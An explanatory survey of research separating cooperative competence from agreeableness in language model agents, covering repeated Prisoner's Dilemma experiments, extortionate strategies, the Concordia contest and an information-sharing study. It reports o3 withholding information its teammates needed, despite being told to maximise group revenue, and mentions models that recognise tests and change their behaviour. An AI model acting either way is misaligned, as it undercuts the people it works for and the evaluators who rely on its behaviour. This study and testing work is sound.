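# Telling cooperative competence apart from mere agreeableness in language model agents

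## What cooperative competence and agreeableness are

Language model agents increasingly negotiate prices, share resources and divide up work with other agents as well as with the people who use them. Researchers studying whether these agents get along usually start by counting how often they cooperate, but that count doesn't distinguish between two traits that look alike when the partner is friendly. *Cooperative competence* is the ability to reach mutually beneficial outcomes with willing partners while limiting losses to unwilling ones. *Agreeableness* is a tendency to accommodate, concede and avoid conflict whatever the other party does.

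An experiment with three OpenAI models shows that the difference can appear when an opponent refuses to cooperate. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had each model play a ten-round game against simple fixed opponents, a hundred times per opponent. In each round, both sides chose "Cooperate" or "Defect". Before play, the researchers gave each model its own scores from a standard personality questionnaire, on which all three had rated themselves more agreeable than people do (4.24 to 4.27 out of 5, against a human average of 3.66). GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5 both cooperated at a high rate with an opponent that always cooperated, so those games alone would not have distinguished them. Against an opponent that always defected, GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated often, more often than it had without the personality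 scores, and earned slightly less as a result. GPT-5, which the researchers ran at its minimal reasoning setting, mostly defected.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma over ten rounds

The game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. It is a *mixed-motive game*, meaning that the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a sale but disagree about the price. More narrowly, it is a *social dilemma*: each party gains by defecting, but all lose if everyone does. *Defection* is the action that benefits the actor at the other parties' expense. These are the usual payoffs, with player A's points first:

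| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, A does better by defecting whatever B does, scoring 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. B can reason the same way, so they end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since, as *Replicating Axelrod's Tournament* points out, it gives each player an average of only 2.5 points per round.

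Over ten rounds a player can respond to what the other has done. The best-known way of doing so is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Set beside a player that cooperates unconditionally, it gives these totals:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconditional cooperators | 30 | 30 |
| Two tit-for-tat players | 30 | 30 |
| Unconditional cooperator and constant defector | 0 | 50 |
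| Tit-for-tat and constant defector | 9 | 14 |

Tit-for-tat loses the first round to the defector, 0 to 5, and then both score one point in each of the remaining nine rounds. The most any strategy can score against a constant defector is 10, so tit-for-tat gives up one point by cooperating in the first round, while the unconditional cooperator gives up all ten by cooperating in every round.

The same arithmetic gives a measure of *exploitability*, which is how much another agent can gain at this agent's expense by learning how it behaves. A player who discovers that its partner always cooperates can earn 50 points instead of the 30 it would get from mutual cooperation. A player's *best response* is the strategy that earns it the most against a given opponent. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points.

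### Why cooperation can pay

Repetition helps because defecting now can lose a player points later. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* that the same two players meet again. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3). If the player then returns to cooperating, it gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, an expected loss of 3*w*. This exceeds the gain when *w* is above two-thirds. A player who defects in every round gains the same 2 points but loses 2 in each later round, so it does worse on average than a cooperator once *w* is above one-half. With these payoffs, then, a self-interested player does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat if the game lasts more than three rounds on average.

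A known last round undermines this. Nothing follows the tenth round, so both players have reason to defect in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it leads two perfectly rational players to defect throughout if each knows that the other is perfectly rational. A player who expects the opponent to play tit-for-tat should still cooperate until the last round and defect only then. GPT-5 often played this way when Sakai and colleagues left out the personality scores. It therefore cooperated less often with friendly opponents than GPT-4o did, although its play was more calculated.

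The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know which strategy does best in the repeated game. He recounts on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that computer chess tournaments gave him the idea of inviting experts to submit strategies as programs and running them against one another. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry, and it won. It won again when Axelrod held a larger tournament, with 62 entries from experts and hobbyists.

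In *The Evolution of Co-operation* (1984), Axelrod traced tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It never defects first, which keeps it out of needless conflict. It retaliates when the other side defects without cause. It forgives, returning to cooperation once the other side does. And it is easy to read, so a partner soon learns that the way to do well against it is to cooperate. Together these properties amount to *reciprocity*, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not.

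Several people who entered the second tournament thought the main lesson of the first was to forgive, so they wrote programs that let a few defections pass. Less friendly programs exploited this by continuing to defect. Too little forgiveness also lowers scores. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, the two then take turns defecting, and their average falls to 2.5 points a round. Axelrod later found that slightly more generous strategies do better when players make errors, so how much a competent cooperator should forgive depends on how often its partners make mistakes.

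Tit-for-tat also never outscores its opponent in a match. It won the tournaments on its total score over many matches, so outscoring a partner is a poor test of competence. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, accordingly lists "avoid envy" first among the strategy's principles.

### What agreeableness adds and takes away

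An agreeable agent lacks one of Axelrod's four properties, retaliation. Research on human personality also suggests that agreeable people retaliate less. In the Big Five, the five-trait model behind the questionnaire that Sakai and colleagues used, the core motive of agreeableness is keeping harmony between people. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) reviews evidence that agreeable people more readily accept unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. HEXACO, a rival six-trait model, separates honesty-humility, which covers dealing fairly with people one could exploit, from agreeableness, which covers patience and tolerance toward people who have behaved badly, and a person can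 be high in one and low in the other.

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), Ong, Lye and colleagues produced the tolerant profile artificially. They shifted the internal activations of Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, toward agreeableness while it played the repeated dilemma. Its median rate of cooperation with a constant defector rose from 0 to 44%, and its median rate of retaliation against an opponent that moved at random fell from 100% to 25%.

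A willingness to cooperate can help or hurt an agent. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) describes a simulation, without language models, in which agreeableness set each player's baseline willingness to cooperate. Agreeableness helped players when the history of play affected their choices and hurt them when their choices depended mostly on the trait.

### Ability, inclination and the reasons for cooperating

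Cecilia Elena Tilli's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates an agent's *capabilities*, what it can do, from its *propensities*, what it tends to do. In her example, an agent may be able to deceive but seldom do it. Cooperative competence is a capability and agreeableness is a propensity, so an agent can have both or neither.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found models that had one without the other. Ten copies of the same model had to complete tasks using pieces of information that other copies held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and every copy was told to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 95% of the best possible score, so o3 knew how to ask for what it needed and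 hand in finished work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, the score was 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, scoring 86% when it only had to share and 26% when it had to organise its own requests. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests when nothing was automated but scored 17% when software issued them, and trouble handling the volume might explain the low score as well as unwillingness does.

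Even a willing and able agent may cooperate for different reasons. The four that matter here are skill, a settled concern for others, compliance, and failure to understand the game.

A skilled cooperator adjusts to its partner's conduct and to the payoffs. GPT-5's last-round defection fits this description. It also shows that skill at collecting points is narrower than cooperative competence, because GPT-5 gained 2 points by defecting while a willing partner lost 3.

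Concern for others is different. It is compatible with competence, so helping at a loss does not prove that an agent is incompetent. A parent who lets a child win at cards still understands the rules. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which an agent either answers a question for its own reward or pays to uncover a hidden hazard in another agent's task. In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the agent's share of the team's payoff, so that in some cases the agent clearly lost more by helping than it gained. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of those cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both scored perfectly on understanding the payoffs. In their written reasons, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

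It is less clear how settled the concern was. In the full game, where the partner was also a live model, Fable 5 looked up the hazard in 55.6% of episodes when doing so was free. The rate fell to 5.6% at a cost of 0.15 and to zero at 0.40. A pair in which both agents helped would have gained overall at any cost below 0.30. An agent that almost always helps in one setting and almost never in a similar one may be responding to how the choice is presented.

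Compliance means cooperating because someone asks for it or seems to want it. Sakai and colleagues tested this, in effect, when they set the agreeableness score in the prompt to its minimum, along with a sentence describing the model as competitive and self-interested. GPT-4o and GPT-5 stopped cooperating altogether, even with opponents that always cooperated. At the maximum score, GPT-4o cooperated with constant defectors more, and earned less on average, than under any other personality setting. Much of the cooperation therefore followed the prompt. If an agent follows the other player's wishes just as readily, that player can exploit it. Compliance is closely related to *sycophancy*, which means matching a person's stated views or wishes at the expense of accuracy or the task.

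Human generosity is ambiguous in a similar way. In two studies with 560 participants, Zhao and colleagues found that politeness, the part of agreeableness that involves respecting others and following norms, was associated with prosocial choices in all their games, while compassion was not.

An agent may also cooperate without understanding the game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had open models play fifty rounds against copies of themselves, giving only their choices and no reasoning. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated every time. Changing the size of the payoffs made little difference, but most of the cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Renaming the actions "Circle" and "Square" cut cooperation to between 36% and 52%, and in six randomly generated dilemmas with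 neutral names it ranged from 0 to 39%.

Yet the same three models defected when their partner was Llama-3-8B, which defects almost constantly. They would have done well in the test that GPT-3.5-turbo did badly in, so a hostile partner is not enough to reveal a misunderstanding. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the cooperation to a circuit that the words trigger, and deny that the models lack competence. Their own results make that hard to accept in full. Across 48 random games with neutral names, Llama-3-70B's play never came close to an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Qwen2.5-72B's play came close in 42% of the games.

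### False reassurance

Tilli's warning for the Cooperative AI Foundation concerns cooperation of this uncomprehending kind. A developer puts agents through a Prisoner's Dilemma, sees a high rate of cooperation and takes it as a sign that they will behave safely among other agents. But an agent that cannot pursue a goal consistently will produce "cooperation" and "defection" with no strategic intention behind either. Tilli expects later agents to be better strategists. If the early ones cooperated only because they failed to see the advantage in defecting, or failed to act on it, their good record says nothing about what the later ones will do, and the developer has drawn false reassurance from it. Tilli would rather measure properties such as exploitability one at a time, and keep simulated dilemmas for checking whether those properties predict what happens. (The design of such tests has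 further pitfalls, among them models that recognise a test as a test.)

Part of the argument's premise is out of date, because strategic incompetence does not explain how GPT-5.6 Sol played Malenfant's scripted game. Sol understood the payoffs perfectly and switched between helping and not helping almost exactly where a self-interested agent should. Its choices still support the worry behind the argument, since it never helped just below the point where helping benefited it and always helped just above. Malenfant had given Sol a private payoff to maximise, however, so it was also following instructions. Fable 5 faced the same payoffs, understood them equally well and mostly helped anyway. On this evidence, greater competence can remove the cooperation that came from confusion, but it does not settle whether concern for others will replace it.

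Developers fine-tune their models to be helpful and harmless. Tilli expects this to account for most of the propensities that current models show, which makes those propensities a poor guide to agents that companies will train for other purposes. In a chat, the model should normally serve the person making requests. An agent that bargains for a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, also receives requests and complaints from the other side, whose interests partly conflict with the principal's. A habit of accommodating whoever is speaking can then hurt the principal. Training on human preferences is one suspected source of that habit, through sycophancy. However, when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared instruction-tuned and base models, they found that the internal push toward "Cooperate" was there before instruction tuning, which only adjusted its strength.

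## Tests that can separate the two

The simplest test of cooperation is *self-play*, in which copies of a model play one another, and the simplest result to report is how often they cooperate. That rate can't distinguish a skilled cooperator from an agreeable one. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, and so do two unconditional cooperators. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, which never occurs in either pairing.

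Pairing a model with other models helps separate cooperative competence from agreeableness. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study, the three models that cooperated in every round of self-play also cooperated with one another and defected only against Llama-3-8B.

Averaging over partners can hide the difference between competence and agreeableness. Suppose half the partners always cooperate and half always defect. Over ten rounds with each partner, tit-for-tat cooperates ten times with a cooperator and once with a defector, or 55% of the time overall. A player that ignores its partners and cooperates at random 55% of the time gets the same rate. A useful test therefore has to record whom the agent cooperated with and what happened in the previous round.

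### Fixed opponents and conditional rates

One way to tell cooperative competence from agreeableness is to run the agent against a panel of simple programs, as Sakai and colleagues did. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used thirteen such programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma in a study of 25 models.

When paired with a program that always defects, a competent agent stops cooperating after a round or two, while an agreeable one continues. A program that chooses by coin toss is a subtler test. Cooperating with it earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3, and the agent can't influence its choices, so a competent agent should defect once it has worked this out. Tit-for-tat is of little use here because both kinds of agent cooperate with it. The tests should also include a program that always cooperates,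 to identify agents that stop cooperating with defectors only because they defect against everyone.

Another useful opponent is "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes that this strategy exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects once by mistake against an agreeable partner, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting because the partner keeps cooperating. If the partner retaliates, the strategy's payoff drops to 1 and it switches back to cooperation.

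From any record of play, researchers can also calculate how often the agent cooperates after the opponent has cooperated and how often it does so after the opponent has defected. Both rates are 100% for an unconditional cooperator, while tit-for-tat scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. A competent agent should show a wide gap between the two but sometimes forgive a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern in Affonso's games, cooperating 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection.

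The second rate can mislead when it pools many opponents, because most of the defections then come from programs that defect constantly, and refusing to forgive those is sensible. A cleaner test of forgiveness is to pair the agent with a program that defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game.

None of this shows whether the agent has understood its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) looked for that understanding directly. As DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reasoned about its next move, the researchers estimated after each sentence how likely the model thought its opponent was to always cooperate, and how likely the model itself was to defect. Researchers could use such estimates to check whether an agent's cooperation changes with its view of its partner.

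### A known last round

An agent that cooperates only for the sake of future rounds should defect in a round it knows is the last. An agreeable agent should keep cooperating, but so should one with a settled concern for its partner, which makes this test ambiguous on its own. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero in the tenth and last round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. People typically cooperate in the last round 10 to 20% of the time. Opus 4.6's last-round behavior alone might suggest that it gives way to anyone, but its low rate of cooperation after defections rules that out.

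A variant keeps the end of the game uncertain but changes the chance that each round is the last. The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) set this chance at 10%, 25% or 75%. With the usual payoffs, a calculating player should cooperate with tit-for-tat at 10% and 25%, where the chance of another round is above two-thirds, and defect at 75%. An agreeable player would cooperate equally often in all three cases.

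### An extortionate opponent

An agent can also lose heavily to an opponent that cooperates most of the time. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that one player can fix a relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. The strategies that do this, called *zero-determinant* strategies, need to remember only the previous round, and a longer memory gives the other player no advantage against them.

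Some of these strategies are extortionate. Mutual defection pays 1 point a round, and an extortioner with a factor of 3 makes sure that its own gain above that point is three times the victim's:

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (victim's score − 1)

In Press and Dyson's example, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the victim defected, 7/26 after it defected and the victim cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection.

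Suppose the victim always cooperates, and let *v* be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates too. In the long run, *v* must satisfy

*v* = (11/13)*v* + (7/26)(1 − *v*)

which gives *v* = 7/11. The victim gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The same method gives the results for other replies:

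| Victim's play | Victim's points per round | Extortioner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So the victim scores higher over a long match by yielding. Defecting earns it more points in that round but lowers the chance that the extortioner will cooperate in the next one, from 11/13 to 1/2 or from 7/26 to zero. Tit-for-tat does badly because its total never falls more than 5 points behind its opponent's. Over a long match their averages must then be equal, and under the extortioner's equation they can be equal only at 1 point each.

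Refusal could be worthwhile if the extortioner might change. Refusing lowers the victim's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If the extortioner then switches to fair play, the victim earns 3 points a round, 1.09 more than it got by yielding, so five rounds of fair play would make up for six rounds of refusal. Press and Dyson compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an unfair split hurts both sides. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in their words, "gone to lunch", resistance is futile. *Outlearning extortioners* examines "unbending" strategies, which can lead a learning extortioner towards fairness.

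Against an extortioner, a competent agent would resist for a while, see whether the extortioner relents, and accept a payoff of 1.91 if it doesn't, while an agreeable agent would yield from the start. A test that separates them needs both an extortioner that never changes and one that gives way when its victim resists. If the test includes only the unchanging one, the agreeable agent scores higher.

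This makes an experiment by Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, harder to interpret. They had five small open models play thirty-round games against two extortionate programs and two generous ones, then subtracted each model's cooperation rate against the extortionate programs from its rate against the generous ones. The difference averaged 0.29 for three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and −0.03 for two ordinary instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). The researchers call the second result "passive compliance".

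But their extortioners never relented, so complying scored the most, and the reasoning models that pulled back mostly ended up near mutual defection. People can look compliant by this measure too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which human players came to cooperate about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. Extortion scored more than generosity when the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more often after its opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated, which is better evidence of a failure to reciprocate because it is hard to explain as calculation.

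An agent trained only on its own score can learn to give in to extortion. In Press and Dyson's simulations, a player changed its strategy in small steps to improve its own score against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs, the player ended up at the outcome the extortioner's strategy was designed to produce, scoring 1.59 points a round to the extortioner's 3.94.

### Leaving the game, and a trained exploiter

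The victim in these games has to keep playing, whereas a buyer can usually go to another seller. A test can add a similar option by letting the agent leave and receive a fixed number of points for each remaining round. If the offer is 2 points a round, a competent agent should leave an extortioner that will not relent but stay with a tit-for-tat player, with whom it can earn 3. If the offer is 1.5 points, it should stay with both. An agreeable agent may stay with the extortioner whatever the offer, or leave whatever the offer to avoid a quarrel. A competent agent's choice depends on the size of the offer.

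Opponents that follow preset rules may miss a weakness that no researcher anticipated. The most demanding test is to stop the agent from learning and train an opponent to earn as much as possible against it. Researchers have done this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. If the agent is merely agreeable, the opponent soon learns to defect in every round. The best it can learn against tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

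The opponent's score gives a minimum for the agent's exploitability, because a badly trained opponent may find none of the agent's weaknesses. Besides the usual question of how easily others can exploit an agent, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks whether the agent protects itself or penalizes those who try to exploit it.

### Scores in a population

Agents at large will meet many kinds of partner, so researchers also measure the average payoff against a mixed field. The ranking depends heavily on who is in the field. This table gives the row player's points over ten rounds, with the average for a field that contains equal numbers of each type:

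| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 23.0 |
| Constant defector | 50 | 14 | 10 | 24.7 |

The defector comes first, but only because a third of the field lets it take 50 points. *Replicator dynamics* shows what happens when success changes the field. Each type's share of the population grows or shrinks at a rate equal to

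share × (the type's average score − the population's average score)

so types that score above the average become more common. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) describes one process behind the equation. Players meet at random and build up an average score. Each of them occasionally looks at another player and, if that player is doing better, may copy its strategy, with a likelihood that rises with the gap in scores.

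Starting from equal shares, the defectors in the table grow to just under 40% of the population while the unconditional cooperators dwindle. The defectors then run short of players to exploit, so tit-for-tat overtakes them and they die out. At the end, about one player in six is still an unconditional cooperator, safe among players who retaliate. If the share of unconditional cooperators rose above four-ninths, a new defector would average more than 30 points and defection would spread again. Agreeable agents can therefore endanger others as well as themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average payoffs for six models before and after replicator dynamics. It describes players that always cooperate as second-order free riders, because they leave others to punish defectors.

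Extortioners do poorly by this measure. When two of them meet, each would have to gain three times as much as the other. That is possible only if both gain nothing, so they settle into mutual defection. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* accordingly reports that such strategies don't take over evolving populations.

Running enough matches between language models for this kind of analysis is slow. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) instead had models describe strategies in words and then turned the descriptions into programs. Every program played every other for 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, so a strategy that couldn't forgive an accident would do worse.

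### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

A payoff matrix leaves out persuasion, promises and most of what people do when they cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that tried to include them. The contest used Concordia, a simulation environment where agents act by writing text and a "game master" decides what happens next.

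Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around the model, such as its memory and planning steps. The agents played in five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants in a reality show playing small social dilemmas. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final scores came from scenarios and partners they hadn't seen.

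The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of group. As a "resident", copies of the agent made up the majority and outsiders made up the rest. If the outsiders were uncooperative, this tested whether the copies could keep cooperating with each other. As a "visitor", the agent joined a group that already had its own habits and had to work out how to fit in. An agreeable agent might do well as a visitor among friendly partners but fail as a resident.

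The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. In a statistical model of the agents' abilities, the best agents' main strength appeared to be persuasion, while the worst agents appeared to be distinguished by difficulty in discouraging antisocial behaviour.

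That last finding is the most relevant to agreeableness, but it rests on the organisers' labels for the scenarios, not on counts of what the agents did. Most of the partners were inclined to cooperate, so the overall score is a weak measure of exploitability. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice than in the final, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so the contest is now more useful as a design than as a measure of what models can do.

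### Unwilling or unable

A low score doesn't show whether an agent was unwilling or unable to cooperate. To distinguish the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of an exchange at a time. Each group of ten agents held a hundred pieces of information between them and played for twenty rounds. Every agent always had two tasks open, each needing four pieces, and a public directory listed who held what. Perfect play completed about 204 tasks. The first three columns give each model's output as a percentage of that, and the last two show how its ordinary output changed under two remedies.

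| Model | Nothing automated | Agent only answers requests | Agent only requests and submits | With written procedure | With bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
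| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |

The bonus paid the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information it shared. o3's output nearly tripled with the bonus, so o3 could have shared more without it. Its private reasoning suggests why it held back. The researchers found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's recorded thoughts and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Although the environment had no market, o3 described one piece of information in its notes as "a great bargaining chip".

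The evidence on GPT-5-mini is less clear. It did well when it only had to make requests and submit work, which suggests it was unwilling to cooperate rather than unable. Yet the written procedure, which told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit at once, helped it more than the bonus did. It may have withheld partly because it did not infer that an instruction to maximise the group's revenue required it to share.

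The experiment can't identify agreeableness by itself, because agents lost nothing by sharing and had no reason to refuse. Researchers would still need to test a willing but disorganised model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash against a hostile opponent to find out whether its willingness has limits.

### What can spoil the results

The Prisoner's Dilemma is so widely written about that models' training data very likely includes it, along with advice on how to play it. A model may therefore reproduce tit-for-tat from memory but fail at an unfamiliar problem with the same structure. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises this objection to experiments in which groups of models appear to develop their own conventions. The researchers asked models whether they recognised the experiment as a coordination game and whether they could predict that it would settle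 on a single outcome. A model that can do both may be recalling the result it appears to discover.

Neutral action names make recall harder. Affonso labelled the two actions with a pair of letters picked at random for each game, such as J and F, and shuffled the order of the actions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated new payoffs, and cooperation fell sharply. A competent agent should play much the same way under any labels.

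The wording around the payoffs matters too. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the researchers gave models the same ten-round game in a plain, a moralised and a risk-centred version, and presented the history of play either as a table or as a story. They compared how much each change shifted cooperation when a model played fixed programs and when two models played each other. When two models play, each one's opening moves become part of what the other responds to, so a small effect of wording could grow or fade over the rounds, and tests against fixed programs can't show which.

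Instructions are harder to deal with, since an agent has to have some goal. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) points out that a prompt praising defection will produce heavily biased data. Even an ordinary instruction to maximise points leaves open whether to count the points from this round or the whole match. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reasoned that if the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* this round and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, so defecting is always better. This is correct for a single round but a poor strategy over thirty. After a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a round may not give the best total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and with extortionate opponents widened from 0.53 to 0.80.

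Telling an agent to maximise its total over the match is a fair way to test what it can do, but researchers can learn little from this about what it tends to do. To learn that, they also need to run the game without the instruction and compare the results. If an agent cooperates when told to cooperate, defects when told to win and has no steady pattern otherwise, the test has mostly measured obedience.

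Some errors come from a benchmark's software or analysis rather than from the models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is a correction by researchers who rechecked the raw records of 1,855 games from their own benchmark. When the software couldn't find an answer in a model's output, it had entered a default move and counted it as the model's choice. An apparent collapse under a different framing came from a zero that the analysis had silently inserted. Reasoning models are especially prone to such faults because they can use up their text allowance before giving an answer. If the default is "cooperate", a model that never answers will look like the most agreeable player.

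Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In her paper for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli considers this risk especially great in simulated dilemmas, which look little like the work companies give agents. She expects that testing one property at a time will make it easier, at least for some properties, to build tasks that models don't recognise as tests. A test of exploitability, for example, might be a routine purchase in which the supplier keeps asking for a little more.

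## Returning cooperation and answering defection in repeated games

Early experiments with language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma revealed opposite faults. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, regardless of how the researchers named or ordered the actions.

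This may not have been a fault, because a player who knows that its partner will cooperate regardless earns most by defecting. GPT-4 defected in every round when the researchers told it in advance what the program would do. When they instead said that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in the third round. So it could forgive a defection that looked like a mistake, but only after being told that mistakes were possible.

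In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play hundred-round games against programs that each cooperated with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people usually are, and they were especially forgiving towards programs that defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with the program that never defected, but it cooperated less than 30% of the time with all the others. None of the three models was ever nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once.

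The programs' moves didn't depend on what the models did, so defecting earned the most against all of them. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore lost points by being patient and gained nothing in return. Some of this apparent patience may have had another cause. Facing a constant defector, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting if its prompt held only the last ten rounds, but if the prompt held the whole record, it gradually started cooperating again and was doing so fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favours positive words and makes poor use of long prompts.

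Small open models can look merely agreeable. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated in nearly every round. People in the comparison data cooperated more when they kept the same partner, whose goodwill could benefit them in later rounds, than when partners changed. The models as a group cooperated slightly less when they kept the same partner.

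### Twenty-five models compared

Affonso's comparison is the widest so far, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, coordination problems and social dilemmas. The models played similarly in the competitive and coordination games. They differed far more in ten games that Affonso groups together as tests of cooperation, four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these ten games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

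Cooperation rates also differed between successive versions of the same model. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Affonso's headline 33-fold fall compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is smaller than the Mini models; between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the fall is eightfold. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3).

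The larger models followed no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Google's rate had been rising, but it fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that replaces one version with the next can't assume that its agent will treat partners as before, or that any of these figures will hold for a later model.

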